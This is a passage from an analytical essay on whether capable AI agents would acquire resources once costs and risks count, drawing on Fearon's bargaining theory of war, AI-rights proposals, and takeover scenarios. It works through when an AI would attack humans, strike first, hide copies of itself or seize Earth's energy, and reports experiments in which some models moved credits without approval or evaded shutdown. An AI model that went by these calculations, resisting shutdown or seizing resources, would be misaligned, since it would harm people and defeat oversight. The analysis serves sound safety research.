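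If each success adds 10% instead of 10 units, every attempt multiplies the agent's expected total by 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, so an agent that values every unit equally should always make another attempt. After 20 attempts, it has a 36% chance of making about 673 units and a 64% chance of making none. The average is 241 units, which such an agent should prefer to a certain 100. An agent that needs 200 units and gains nothing from more should stop after the eighth success.

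Attempts are rarely independent, though. An early one may arouse suspicion and make later ones riskier. Or the risk may depend mostly on a fixed fact, such as whether the owner keeps accounts. In that case the attempts tend to succeed or fail together, and the overall risk is closer to 5% than to 64%.

### Fighting over a prize

When somebody else already has the resources, the agent may have to fight for them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why states ever fight, given that they know beforehand that wars are costly.

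Suppose two sides want a prize worth 100. If they fight, the first has a 70% chance of winning it all, and the fight costs each side 15. Fighting is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 15, or 55, to the first side, and 0.3 × 100 − 15, or 15, to the second. If they divide the prize peacefully and the first side gets 60, both do better than they would by fighting. The same is true of any division that gives the first side more than 55 and less than 85. In general, with the prize set at 1, a probability *p* that side A wins, and costs *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ, both sides prefer peace if A's share lies between

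*p* − *c*ᴬ and *p* + *c*ᴮ

The width of this bargaining range is *c*ᴬ + *c*ᴮ, the total that a fight would destroy. However small that total is, some peaceful division is better for both sides than fighting.

A common explanation of war is that the expected benefits outweigh the expected costs. Fearon replies that this isn't enough. If fighting is worth 55 to the first side and the second side is offering 60, fighting is better than getting nothing, but its net value compared with accepting the offer is −5. Anyone who predicts that an agent will seize resources by force has to explain why no available deal is better.

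Fearon assumes that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they like and that neither likes gambling. He thinks few leaders would stake everything on a war when they could have an equal share for certain, and mentions Hitler as a possible exception. A dislike of gambling is harder to assume in an agent with an arbitrary goal. Suppose the odds are even and an agent needs at least 80 to achieve any of its goal. Its rival can expect 35 from fighting, so the rival won't let the agent have more than 65. That share is useless to the agent, while a fight gives it a 50% chance of having 85 after costs.

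Even these two could do better by tossing a coin for the whole prize. The agent would have the same 50% chance without a fight, and its rival could expect 50 instead of 35. Fearon notes that Mafia families have allocated construction contracts by lottery to avoid wars. But this works only if the loser accepts the result. If the rival loses the toss, it gets nothing, and it could still expect 35 from a fight.

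### Why the two sides may fight anyway

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational sides may miss a deal that suits them both, and a third that he finds weaker.

One obstacle to a deal is private information. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and fighting costs each side 15. If the first side thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and the second thinks its own chance is 60%, they value fighting at 75 and 45. Together they would demand 120, so no division of the prize satisfies both. Fearon argues that fully rational sides with the same information would agree about the odds, so at least one of them must know something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each has a motive to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, and a side that reveals how it plans to win may lose the plan's advantage.

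Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to AI systems with roughly human abilities and expects this problem to be unusually severe. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. The two sides might also analyse the same evidence very differently. Some people may never consider bargaining with an AI because they are sure AIs can only be obedient tools.

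The other convincing reason is that the sides may be unable to commit to a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff to enforce it, neither can rely on the other's promise to leave him alone. Expecting to meet many more times doesn't help, because a gunslinger who is killed can't punish the other for breaking the promise.

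This problem grows with the advantage of striking first. Suppose the first side would win 80% of the fights it started and 60% of those its rival started. It would keep the peace if its share were above 65, and its rival would keep the peace if that share were below 75, so a deal is still possible. If the figures are 90% and 50%, the first side needs more than 75 and its rival will allow less than 65. No division is then safe from a surprise attack, although both sides would prefer many divisions to war. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages more often narrow the range of workable deals and make other problems harder to solve.

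The weaker reason is that some prizes can't be divided. The dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and only one could. But states can usually compensate the side that goes without by offering money or concessions on other matters, and they have often bought territory, as the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. Goldstein's example of an off-switch for AI systems is difficult for another reason, which is that a side that lets its opponent install one becomes weaker in every later dispute. It therefore has to consider later deals as well as this one.

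### Trade or seizure

Trade is another way to get what somebody else has, and some writers think this makes advanced AI much less dangerous. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss two of them, Hall and Waser, who argued that powerful AI systems would behave ethically because cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that their model agent trades only as long as trading brings in more than the agent could get by force or other means. They accept that trade may be the easiest way to get resources from people, but only if the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. If it is, they expect it to take the resources instead of trading for them.

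Their rule leaves out the chance that force will fail, but the break-even formula can account for it. Suppose successful seizure is worth 100 to the agent, failure is worth 0, and trade is worth 80. The agent should try seizure only if the risk of failure is below 20%. If trade is worth 95, the limit is 5%. The usefulness of the goods doesn't by itself determine whether an agent will trade or steal, because the agent wants the same goods in both cases.

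Trade can also go on for years, while many goods can be stolen only once. If seizing everything brings in 100 and ends the trade, and trading brings in 10 a year, then trading is better after ten years for an agent that doesn't discount the future. A long horizon strengthened the case for getting machines in the workshop, but here it favours leaving other people's property alone. It favours seizure instead if the agent can use the stolen resources to produce more than 10 a year. So the choice depends partly on whether the present owners produce more of what the agent wants than it could produce with their land and equipment.

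### Contracts between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein's article is about AIs strong enough to have some chance of escaping human control but not to be sure of it. They argue that present law puts humans and such AIs in much the same position as the gunslingers. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutting down or retraining an AI. They illustrate the incentives with these payoffs.

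| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In this example, war destroys 4,000 of the 6,000 units that peace would have produced. That loss doesn't prevent war, because attacking a peaceful opponent destroys only 1,000 units and gives the attacker the other 5,000. If the attacker got only 2,900, neither side would want to attack as long as it expected the other to stay peaceful. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible. They use a prisoner's dilemma because it is a common model of conflict without law, and because it is the hardest kind to escape.

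Giving AIs a right not to be shut down might prevent war between AIs and humans. In Salib and Goldstein's example, this right lets an AI keep 1,500 if it obeys humans, compared with 1,000 if it rebels, while humans get 3,500 from its obedience. Both sides then prefer this arrangement to war. But the arrangement would fail if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. There would then be only 3,999 to share, while the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer its obedience to leaving it alone. Humans would also gain by withdrawing the right later, and the AIs would know this.

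Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. They argue that trade creates value, while protection from shutdown mostly moves it from one side to the other. Without enforceable contracts, sellers won't deliver before payment and buyers won't pay before delivery, so a sale that would benefit both may never happen. If courts enforce contracts, humans and AIs can make many small deals, and the more deals they expect to make, the more continued peace is worth to them. Once peace is worth more than 5,000 to each side, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

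This answers Fearon's point about the gunslingers better than repetition alone would. Each gunslinger wants the other dead, however often they meet, whereas a trader loses a source of income if her partner dies. Even under the proposal, if the other payoffs are unchanged, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 rather than 0. The two sides must therefore trust each other's intentions, and Salib and Goldstein admit that no court could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, since nobody would be left to sue. Fearon thinks a few rational parties could usually solve such a problem by talking, provided they all like peace best.

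### Less acquisition or more peaceful acquisition?

In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, AIs provide a cure for a deadly cancer and humans pay them in computing power. The AIs still acquire resources, possibly a lot of them. So the costs of conflict may not make an agent acquire less, and may only lead it to buy what it would otherwise have stolen.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a related objection from one of their critics, Rory Svarc, that states often seek power and have conflicting goals without destroying one another. They have some sympathy with this but give two reasons for caution. States keep the peace partly by deterrence, which works only if each side can seriously harm the other, and humanity may be unable to deter vastly more powerful AIs. They are also considering a period of thousands of years, over which they think states might well cause a catastrophe on the scale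 of extinction too. Svarc's objection counts against the strong thesis, but not against the claim that agents will pursue resources peacefully, since states that don't destroy their neighbours still tax, trade, and compete for territory.

In Fearon's model, conflict costs reduce acquisition when they are high enough to make a threat to fight not credible. Suppose the first side already holds 40 of the prize of 100. With a 70% chance of winning and a cost of 15, fighting is worth 55 to it, so it can credibly threaten to fight unless its rival hands over at least 15 more. It gains resources without a fight, but only because both sides know how a fight would probably go. If fighting would cost it 35 instead, a war would be worth only 35 to it, less than it already has, so its rival could ignore the threat and give up nothing.

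The agent's own costs therefore limit what it can get by threats, while its rival's costs increase it. If a fight would cost the rival 25 instead of 15, the rival would give up as much as 95 to avoid one. An agent that would suffer little in a war against opponents who would suffer a lot may acquire more than it could if war were harmless to everyone.

The possibility of conflict can even make resources more attractive. If the first side can raise its chance of winning from 70% to 80%, the bargaining range moves from 55–85 to 65–95. Better weapons might then be worth up to 10 to that side, even if it never uses them. Its rival has the same incentive, and if both sides arm equally, the range returns to 55–85 and both are poorer. An agent whose final goal doesn't involve weapons could still join such a race just to keep what it has.

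### Striking early

All this assumes that the balance of power stays the same. If one side is getting stronger, the other may prefer a destructive war now to a peaceful settlement later. Writers on war call this the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

Suppose humans and an AI have a prize of 100 to divide this year and another next year. Each side loses 15 in a war, and the winner takes any prize not yet divided. The AI has a 30% chance of winning this year, but its chance will rise to 80% next year. If the humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 200 − 15, or 125. If they wait, they can expect only 0.2 × 100 − 15, or 5, from a fight next year, so the AI will be able to make them settle for 5. Even if it lets them have all of this year's prize, they get only 105, so they should fight now.

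An enforceable agreement would be better for both sides. If the humans got 65 each year, they would have 130 in total and the AI would have 70, compared with the 45 it can expect from a war now. But the AI can't commit to keeping the agreement once it is stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

The rising side may also strike first. If the AI foresees that the humans will attack, it can expect 45 by waiting. If striking first would raise its chance of winning this year from 30% to 40%, it could expect 65, so it should attack before they do. Goldstein thinks such shifts in power are likely between humans and AIs because AI capabilities keep improving, sometimes suddenly, and AIs may come to improve themselves. He cites later work by Fearon on gradual shifts, which rational sides may be able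 to handle by adjusting their bargain as they go. States could face the same problem with each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an online essay from 2025, argues that a state might attack a rival that was about to develop superintelligent AI, because the rival couldn't credibly promise not to exploit its lead.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects the costs of war to guarantee peace, but it doesn't show that an agent should always acquire resources as fast as it can, because rapid acquisition may be what alarms the other side. Fearon notes that a rising state can have a reason to give up some of its new strength, since doing so may prevent an attack. If the AI could keep its chance of winning next year below 60%, the humans could get more than 125 by waiting, and a peaceful deal could leave the AI with almost 75 instead of 45. The AI would gain by having fewer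 resources, provided that the humans could check that it had given them up. Goldstein's doubts about measuring AI capabilities suggest that this would be difficult to check.

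## Whether acquisition gets cheaper as an agent becomes more capable

The most common reply to objections about cost is that as agents become more capable, the time, effort and risk of getting resources shrink towards nothing, so net value approaches gross value. The agent in the workshop loses 20 hours when it fetches a machine, and its owner may catch it, but a much more capable agent might get the machine in minutes and leave no trace. If the reply is right, we could use the weak thesis alone to predict what a very capable agent will do, even though we can't use it to predict what people do.

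### Resources from other stars

Bostrom expects the cost of getting resources from space to fall "radically" as technology matures. The key technology is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that repairs itself and builds copies of itself from materials it finds. An agent would need to build only one working probe, because its copies could gradually colonise much of the observable universe, provided nobody lives there. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the extra resources were only slightly useful. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use the extra resources to calculate better ways of running the planet or to defend it.

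Bostrom adds that acquisition might continue indefinitely despite steeply falling returns, because the cost keeps falling too. Whether it does depends on whether the returns or the cost fall faster. Suppose the first batch of resources is worth 100 to the agent and costs 10, and each later batch is worth half as much as the one before. If the cost falls by 10% each time, the agent should stop after four batches, because the fifth would be worth 6.25 and cost 6.56. If the cost falls by 60% each time, it should never stop. Probes that copy themselves are closer to the second case, since the agent has to build only the first probe.

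Bostrom argues that impatience need not eventually stop an agent from acquiring resources. Resources gained millions of years from now are worth almost nothing to an impatient agent today, but the cost of gaining them is also millions of years away, so it is discounted by the same factor. The wait between launching a probe and profiting from it still matters. If the wait is 100 years and the agent values each year's results 10% less than the previous year's, a probe has to return about 38,000 times its cost to be worth launching. A factory probably couldn't return that much, but a probe that captures the output of a star might.

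### Taking energy from an inhabited planet

Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend the reply from empty space, which has no owners to resist, to Earth, which has billions. To support their claim that humans' resources would be worth taking, they note that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about another 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in biomass.

An agent that burned every plant and animal on a piece of land would gain only as much energy as perfect solar panels on the same land would collect in ten days, or panels of 20% efficiency in fifty. Most of the land's long-run value lies in the sunlight, and to collect that the agent has to keep control of the land.

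Both figures are gross values. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't estimate what taking the energy would require, but point out how readily humans have drawn a surplus from the biosphere. This is good evidence that gathering energy can yield more than it uses, but humans did it without a whole planet of people trying to stop them. They also consider the suggestion that an agent would find more energy elsewhere. It might be easier to cool computers in space and to put solar panels in the asteroid belt, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the agent could do that and strip the Earth as well, which is right unless the two projects compete for something scarce.

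One response to the problem of resistance borrows Bostrom's idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*. An agent with such an advantage could gain far more by force than by trade, for example by covering the land with robotic laboratories, and humans couldn't prevent it. But this scenario assumes that seizing resources is easy, because it assumes that nobody can stop the agent. It doesn't show that any agent will reach this position, or that getting there is worth the resources and risks required.

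### Absolute power

Tarsney considers absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position would be better for an expected-utility maximiser, since it could choose its favourite outcome. Real agents will probably never have absolute power, but nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small difference to expected utility. An agent that now has little influence might accept large costs or risks to get nearly absolute power.

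An agent should accept only so much risk, even to gain absolute power. In the vaccine laboratory, one agent's expected utility on its present budget was 0.55 and another's was 0.994. Absolute power would be worth 1 to each. If a failed attempt is worth 0, the first agent should accept a risk of failure of up to 45%, and the second no more than 0.6%.

Tarsney would most like to know how probable it is that an agent with unknown goals would seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure is expensive. He leaves the calculation to later work, but suggests that it becomes possible if we draw the utility of each outcome independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The laboratory is small enough to work through. On its present budget, the agent can give one vaccine a 40% chance and leave 30% for each of the others. Suppose it can gamble instead, with a probability *q* of absolute power,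 and will otherwise certainly get the vaccine it likes least. If we rescale its utilities so that its favourite vaccine is worth 1 and its least favourite 0, the remaining one is worth some amount *m*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent should gamble if

*q* > 0.4 + 0.3*m*

No agent should gamble when the chance of success is below 40%, one in three should at 50%, and every agent should above 70%. If the laboratory has the larger budget, it can raise its preferred vaccine to 60%. The condition then becomes *q* > 0.6 + 0.2*m*, and no agent should gamble at 50%. Greater capability can therefore make gambling more or less worthwhile, because it raises both the agent's chance of success and what the agent can expect if it doesn't try.

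Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence will be a good guide to the behaviour of AI agents that have a real chance of gaining nearly absolute power. It may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world with many powerful parties, like today's human world, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for that much power.

### Before the costs have fallen

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares pay more attention to the early stages. They imagine a new artificial superintelligence that wants many strange things, some of them without limit. At first it avoids anything that might lead people to shut it down. It runs a copy of itself where nobody is watching and hides others, perhaps in a solar-powered trailer in the desert. It hires people for small tasks that look innocent in isolation, and works towards building its own factories, which might spread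 across the floor of shallow seas. They expect it to gather resources on a very large scale only after it has removed humanity's ability to interfere.

Most of these steps make later acquisition easier, but the agent has to put in the effort while it is still weak, and any of them might expose it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't quantify the effort or the risk, but they explain why an agent might accept a lot of both. People might build a second superintelligence, which would compete with the first for resources and might destroy it. The first agent doesn't control when this happens, so it might have to act before it is ready. The prospect of a rival raises the break-even risk by lowering the value of the agent's best alternative, which makes even a dangerous attempt more attractive.

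They also expect the agent to prefer fast plans, since a slow plan leaves more time for something to go wrong. If the chance of discovery is 1% each week, it reaches 41% over a year. But building a factory in a week may be much easier to notice than building it over a year, so the faster plan isn't always safer.

### Lower costs and low costs

Gallow has heard people reply in conversation that an agent's costs fall as it becomes more intelligent. He responds that any claim about an agent's costs is a claim about its desires. The people who make this reply usually accept the *orthogonality thesis*, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Gallow argues that if they accept it, they shouldn't assume that costs decrease with intelligence.

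This is a good answer when the agent dislikes the process of acquiring resources. Sia may be unwilling to leave her calculation of pi however clever she is. Becoming a better bank robber wouldn't make Thorstad care less about fairness, though greater ability might help him find a way of getting money that he doesn't object to.

Gallow goes too far in doubting that costs decrease with intelligence at all, because the doubt is much weaker for time, energy and the chance of failure. Suppose the workshop agent finds a way to get its second machine in 2 hours instead of 20, and nothing else changes. It could still take 20 hours if it preferred to, so the improvement can't leave it worse off, whatever it wants. The same is true of an agent that learns to use less fuel or make fewer mistakes.

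But costs that have fallen may still be high. Net value approaches gross value only if the costs are small compared with the gain, and that does depend on what the agent wants. Two hours spent acquiring resources are trivial for an agent that has 1,000 hours to make as many units as it can, but not for an agent fetching you a quart of milk.

### Capable agents have more to lose

An agent that becomes better at getting resources will probably become better at its ordinary work too, so it gives up more output for every hour it spends on acquisition. If the workshop agent now makes 10 units an hour instead of 1, each hour it spends getting a second machine loses it 10 units instead of 1, while the machine would still add 1 unit an hour.

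| | Original agent | Ten times better at production and searching | Ten times better at production, twice as fast at searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output without the second machine | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours needed to get it | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Output if the agent gets it | 160 | 1,078 | 990 |
| Net value | 60 | 78 | −10 |
| Highest acceptable risk of losing everything | 37.5% | 7.2% | none |

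The agent that has improved tenfold at everything gains slightly more from the machine than the original agent did, but should accept only about a fifth of the risk because it has much more to lose. The agent that has improved less at searching shouldn't try to get it. If the machine instead doubled whatever the agent produces, the second agent would make 1,960 units and should accept a risk of up to 49%. So the falling-cost reply is more convincing for resources that multiply an agent's abilities, as computing power may, than for resources that add a fixed amount.

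Being more capable doesn't make conflict safer if rivals improve at the same rate. Suppose a side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength. With strengths of 7 and 3, the first side has a 70% chance, and that doesn't change if both become ten times as strong. Its risk of losing falls only if its share grows. Bostrom concedes that the possible existence of other superintelligences complicates his argument in ways nobody fully understands. He suggests that a superintelligence might suspect that it lives in a computer simulation run by another one. Such an agent might worry about being watched even if it had no visible rivals.

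An agent can lose very little by leaving a resource alone and still lose more than it gains. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, against people who think superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and he won't give a stranger that amount just because he has plenty left.

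That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks small gains don't matter to the rich. But the figure also limits what Earth's sunlight is worth to such an agent. Suppose it already collects the rest of the Sun's light and values light in proportion to the amount. If taking Earth's share carried a risk of more than about one in 2.2 billion of losing everything, it should leave Earth alone. It is hard to say whether humans could pose even that much threat to something that had enclosed the Sun. Sparing Earth might also take more effort than taking its light, since the agent would have to leave a hole in a structure that would otherwise surround the Sun completely.

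### Do AI systems respond to the price?

These calculations are all about ideal agents, and existing AI systems might respond to costs quite differently. No published experiment appears to have gradually raised the cost of acquiring money, computing power or influence and measured how much language models still acquired, and the closest one is about tools instead.

In *AllocBench*, Wang and Xu (2026) showed models a sequence of 60 problems of eight types. A model could acquire a limited number of reusable tools, each of which scored a point for the current problem and every later problem of the same type. Three types were common and five were rare, so a model usually scored higher if it waited to see which types came back. In one version the problems were coloured balls, and the model only had to say whether to keep a colour. In another they were mathematical problems, and the model had to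 write code to claim a type.

In the main tests, the tools were free but the model could have only three, so acquiring one had only the opportunity cost of using up a place. With coloured balls, Claude Opus 4.8 made 4% of its choices the first time it saw a type, and Claude Haiku 4.5 made 28%. When they had to write code, the figures rose to 92% and 99%. GPT-5.6 Sol did better with code, rising only from 24% to 39%, but it reached 100% in a version that tested the scripts and reused them on later problems. So the models could weigh an opportunity cost in a simple game, but mostly failed to when acquiring the tool meant writing a program.

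Wang and Xu then added a visible charge of 0, 10, 20 or 24 points per tool and tested Claude Haiku on 24 sequences. These are some of the results with a limit of three tools. The last two columns show how often the model bought a tool at first sight when it had the opportunity.

| Charge per tool | Best possible score | Score with balls | Score with code | Bought at first sight, balls | Bought at first sight, code |
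|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.7 | 37.5 | 32.7 | 22.7% | 97.3% |
| 10 | 19.7 | 10.1 | 2.9 | 4.9% | 100% |
| 24 | 0.1 | −33.4 | −38.5 | 5.7% | 98.6% |

With coloured balls, the model became more cautious as the charge for tools rose, but it still bought at least one tool in every sequence when the charge was 24 points. At that charge, hardly any tool could earn back the points spent on it, and the model could have scored zero by buying nothing. When limited to one tool, it spent 24 points and got back 13.5 on average. When it had to write code, the charge made almost no difference. This is one fairly small model doing an assigned task, and it may have a habit of writing code whenever it sees a mathematical problem, so the result is weak evidence about whether models would seek money or power.

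*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested resource acquisition in a more familiar sense. It gave ten models seven computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. Some shortcuts involved acquiring resources, such as moving cloud credits from another team without approval or submitting a job through an account with better access to processors. Others involved evading shutdown or overriding maintenance controls. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

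This experiment varied the other parts of net value. When the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless for the task reduced its use by 7.6 percentage points. When the rules forbade it, blocking the official procedure raised its use from 4 runs in 210 to 37. The models therefore responded to the possible gain and to the quality of the alternative, as the net-value formula predicts. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. Monitoring was either present or absent, so the design can't show how much risk of detection a model would accept. Increasing the charge for moving credits with each run would test how the models respond to price.

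Other experiments use simulated worlds with fixed costs. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), an agent loses one unit of power per turn and can take up to 5 units from a shared battery or 10 from a forbidden source. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami told models to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but in only a third of trials when it crossed lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied on both routes. The experiment compared only routes with and without poison. All the compliance rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition.

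InstrumentalEval, the benchmark used in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), contains 76 tasks on which another model judges whether a response shows instrumental behaviour. It measures how often such behaviour appears, but not the effort or resources the behaviour requires.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests models at different levels of risk, but the risk is of a loss shared by the whole group, which they can contribute to prevent. Most models contributed roughly their fair share at every level of risk, including zero. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its fair share at high risk. If models are as insensitive to the risks of acquiring resources, they may pass up some that carry almost no risk and pursue others whose risks outweigh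 their value.

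## Whether the weak thesis stays true, and says anything, net of costs

The weak thesis, as people usually state it, leaves out the costs of acquiring resources. Someone who accepts that these costs matter, but still thinks the thesis contains some truth, could restate it to include them in at least four ways.

| Name | Claim |
|---|---|
| Truism | Any acquisition worth more than all its costs is worth making. |
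| Most-cases claim | For most goals and situations, acquiring more resources is worth the cost. |
| Some-bargain claim | For most goals, at least one available acquisition is worth the cost. |
| Maximum-price claim | Almost every goal gives resources a positive maximum price, so cheaper resources mean more acquisition. |

An agent's maximum price is the largest cost or risk it would accept to acquire the resources. In the workshop, for example, the maximum price of a second machine was 50 hours.

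### The truism

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes costs in its definition of instrumental value. An action has such value when it improves the expected outcome, which depends on costs, constraints and the available alternatives. To compare actions *a* and *b*, we suppose that the agent takes one of them and then follows some fixed rule *r*. Action *a* is better if

V(*a*, then *r*) > V(*b*, then *r*)

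where V is the expected value of everything that follows. In the workshop, *a* could be getting a second machine in 20 hours, *b* could be carrying on, and *r* could be "run every machine you own". Getting the machine is then better, by 160 units to 100. If *r* were "run only the old machine", getting the second one would be worse, by 80 to 100. So even a net definition needs an assumption about how the agent will use what it acquires.

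This definition is sensible, but it applies to anything, not just resources. A haircut is also worth getting whenever it is worth more than it costs. The claim is true by definition and doesn't help us predict what any agent will do.

People can easily fall back on the truism without noticing. Suppose somebody says that acquiring resources helps with almost any goal, and a critic offers Sia's milk errand as a counterexample. The defender might reply that Sia's case doesn't count because hoarding resources wouldn't be worth the costs to her. If the defender gives the same reply to every counterexample, the original claim has become the truism.

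### Goals and their mirror images

The claim that resources are worth acquiring in most cases, net of costs, could be false, so it has content. To test it, we have to decide which goals and situations to count.

Gallow draws Sia's desires at random, under three conditions. A *world* is a complete way things might turn out. Across these random draws, every world must satisfy Sia equally well on average. Each world must be as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. Learning how much Sia likes some worlds must give us no information about how much she likes the others.

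Gallow's Proposition 3 is that, for any two acts, desires drawn in this way are as likely to favour one act as the other. Gallow proves this with some probability theory, but a shorter argument also works. Any set of desires that makes Sia prefer *A* to *B* has a mirror image, in which a world that was 5 points above average is 5 points below. The mirrored desires are just as likely as the originals, and they make Sia prefer *B* to *A*.

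The proposition applies to any two acts, and its proof doesn't involve costs. So although it seems to refute the most-cases claim when *A* is acquiring resources and *B* is leaving them alone, it gives us no reason to think that resources aren't worth what it takes to get them. By the same proof, a random Sia is as likely to prefer burning down her laboratory to making a vaccine as the reverse. The proposition shows that we can't predict which of two fixed courses of action an agent will prefer if we know nothing about what it wants.

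The proof also assumes that every goal is as likely as its reverse. An agent that wants to make as many units as possible would get a second machine, because it could then make 160 units instead of 100. An agent with the reverse goal, to make as few units as possible, would prefer to keep using one machine. People who build workshop robots rarely want the second kind of agent, so the claim that resources are worth acquiring in most cases could be true of the robots they build even if it is false of robots with randomly chosen goals.

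### Whole plans and first steps

Tarsney showed that almost every random agent will accept a free gift that extends its options in every direction. The vaccine laboratory shows how this and Gallow's proposition can both be true, even though they seem to conflict.

The larger budget raises the chance of getting whichever vaccine the agent chooses from 40% to 60%. Spending the larger budget on malaria is better than spending the present one on malaria only for agents that value a malaria vaccine above the average of the other two, which under Gallow's conditions is half of them. But an agent with the larger budget can spend it on the vaccine it values most, so almost every agent gains from having the money.

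On the online forum LessWrong (*All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*), a reader, Jeremy Gillen, similarly objected that Gallow's models contain no action resembling those on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or improving technology. Gallow replied that the aim was to prove things about every model, not a particular one.

Gillen then made the objection more precise. Suppose one plan consists of a million small changes to the world, and another consists of improving technology once and then making 999,999 larger changes. By Proposition 3, the agent is equally likely to prefer either plan. But we want to know whether the best plan is likely to begin with improving technology. Almost all the best plans could begin that way, even though any two plans are equally likely to be preferred. Gillen therefore suggested asking how likely the agent is to choose each first action, instead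 of how likely it is to prefer each complete plan.

Gillen seems to be right about this. Proposition 3 holds in every model, but a person deciding whether to buy a computer doesn't have to compare one fixed way of using it with one fixed way of doing without it.

### A bicycle at different prices

A small model can include both a resource and the cost of getting it. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a long street and has ten minutes to get to whichever house it likes best. It can walk past one house a minute in either direction, so it can reach 21 houses, including the one where it starts. A bicycle would let it pass up to two houses a minute, but the agent would have to wait at its starting point until the bicycle arrived. Each house has a random value to the agent, independent of the others, and the agent doesn't care how it gets there. If it is indifferent about getting the bicycle,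 it tosses a coin.

| Minutes before the bicycle arrives | Houses within reach by bicycle | Agents that do better with it | Agents that do worse with it | Chance that a random agent gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 49% | 0% | 74% |
| 1 | 37 | 43% | 0% | 72% |
| 3 | 29 | 28% | 0% | 64% |
| 5 | 21 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 7 | 13 | 0% | 38% | 31% |

A random agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two houses, as Proposition 3 requires. But the chance that it gets the bicycle ranges from 74% to 31%, depending only on how long the bicycle takes to arrive.

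Even if it's free, the bicycle benefits only about half of these agents, because the others' favorite house is already within walking distance. A car that passed 20 houses a minute would benefit 95% of them if it were available at the start, and 83% if it took seven minutes to arrive. So whether a resource is worth acquiring for most goals depends on how much it extends the agent's reach and how long it takes to get. These are facts about streets and vehicles that we can't work out from the definition of a goal.

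Gallow also shows that if we draw Sia's desires from a normal distribution and she has at least three options, she is somewhat more likely to choose one whose results are predictable. Suppose she can either do something with a certain result or make one of two different attempts, each with two equally likely results. She chooses the certain result about 37% of the time and each attempt about 32% of the time. This counts a little against buying technology with unpredictable effects, while having more choices to make afterwards counts in its favour. Gallow has no general answer about which effect is larger. Neither applies in the street example, where everything is predictable and cyclists go further than walkers at each step but don't choose more often.

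### Goals about the acts themselves

The agent in the street doesn't care how it reaches a house, but Gallow thinks we shouldn't assume the same of Sia. In what he calls a *small-world* decision, two different acts could result in the same world. In a *grand-world* decision, a world includes information about what Sia did, so different acts always lead to different worlds, and she can care about which act she performs. Gallow argues that real agents face grand-world decisions. Sia faces one if, for example, she would rather not leave her calculation of pi.

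Proposition 3 holds in both kinds of decision, but grand worlds also weaken the case for accepting gifts. If "malaria vaccine after accepting the money" and "malaria vaccine after refusing it" are separate worlds, the laboratory example has six worlds instead of three. If we draw their values independently from the same normal distribution, the chance that Sia accepts the free budget falls from almost 100% to about 62%.

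These desires are rather strange, though. Whether Sia loves the prospect of a malaria vaccine after accepting the money has no bearing on whether she would like one after refusing it. It is hard to say that such an agent wants a malaria vaccine at all. For an agent that does want one, and also has mild feelings about accepting money, the figure would be somewhere between 62% and 100%.

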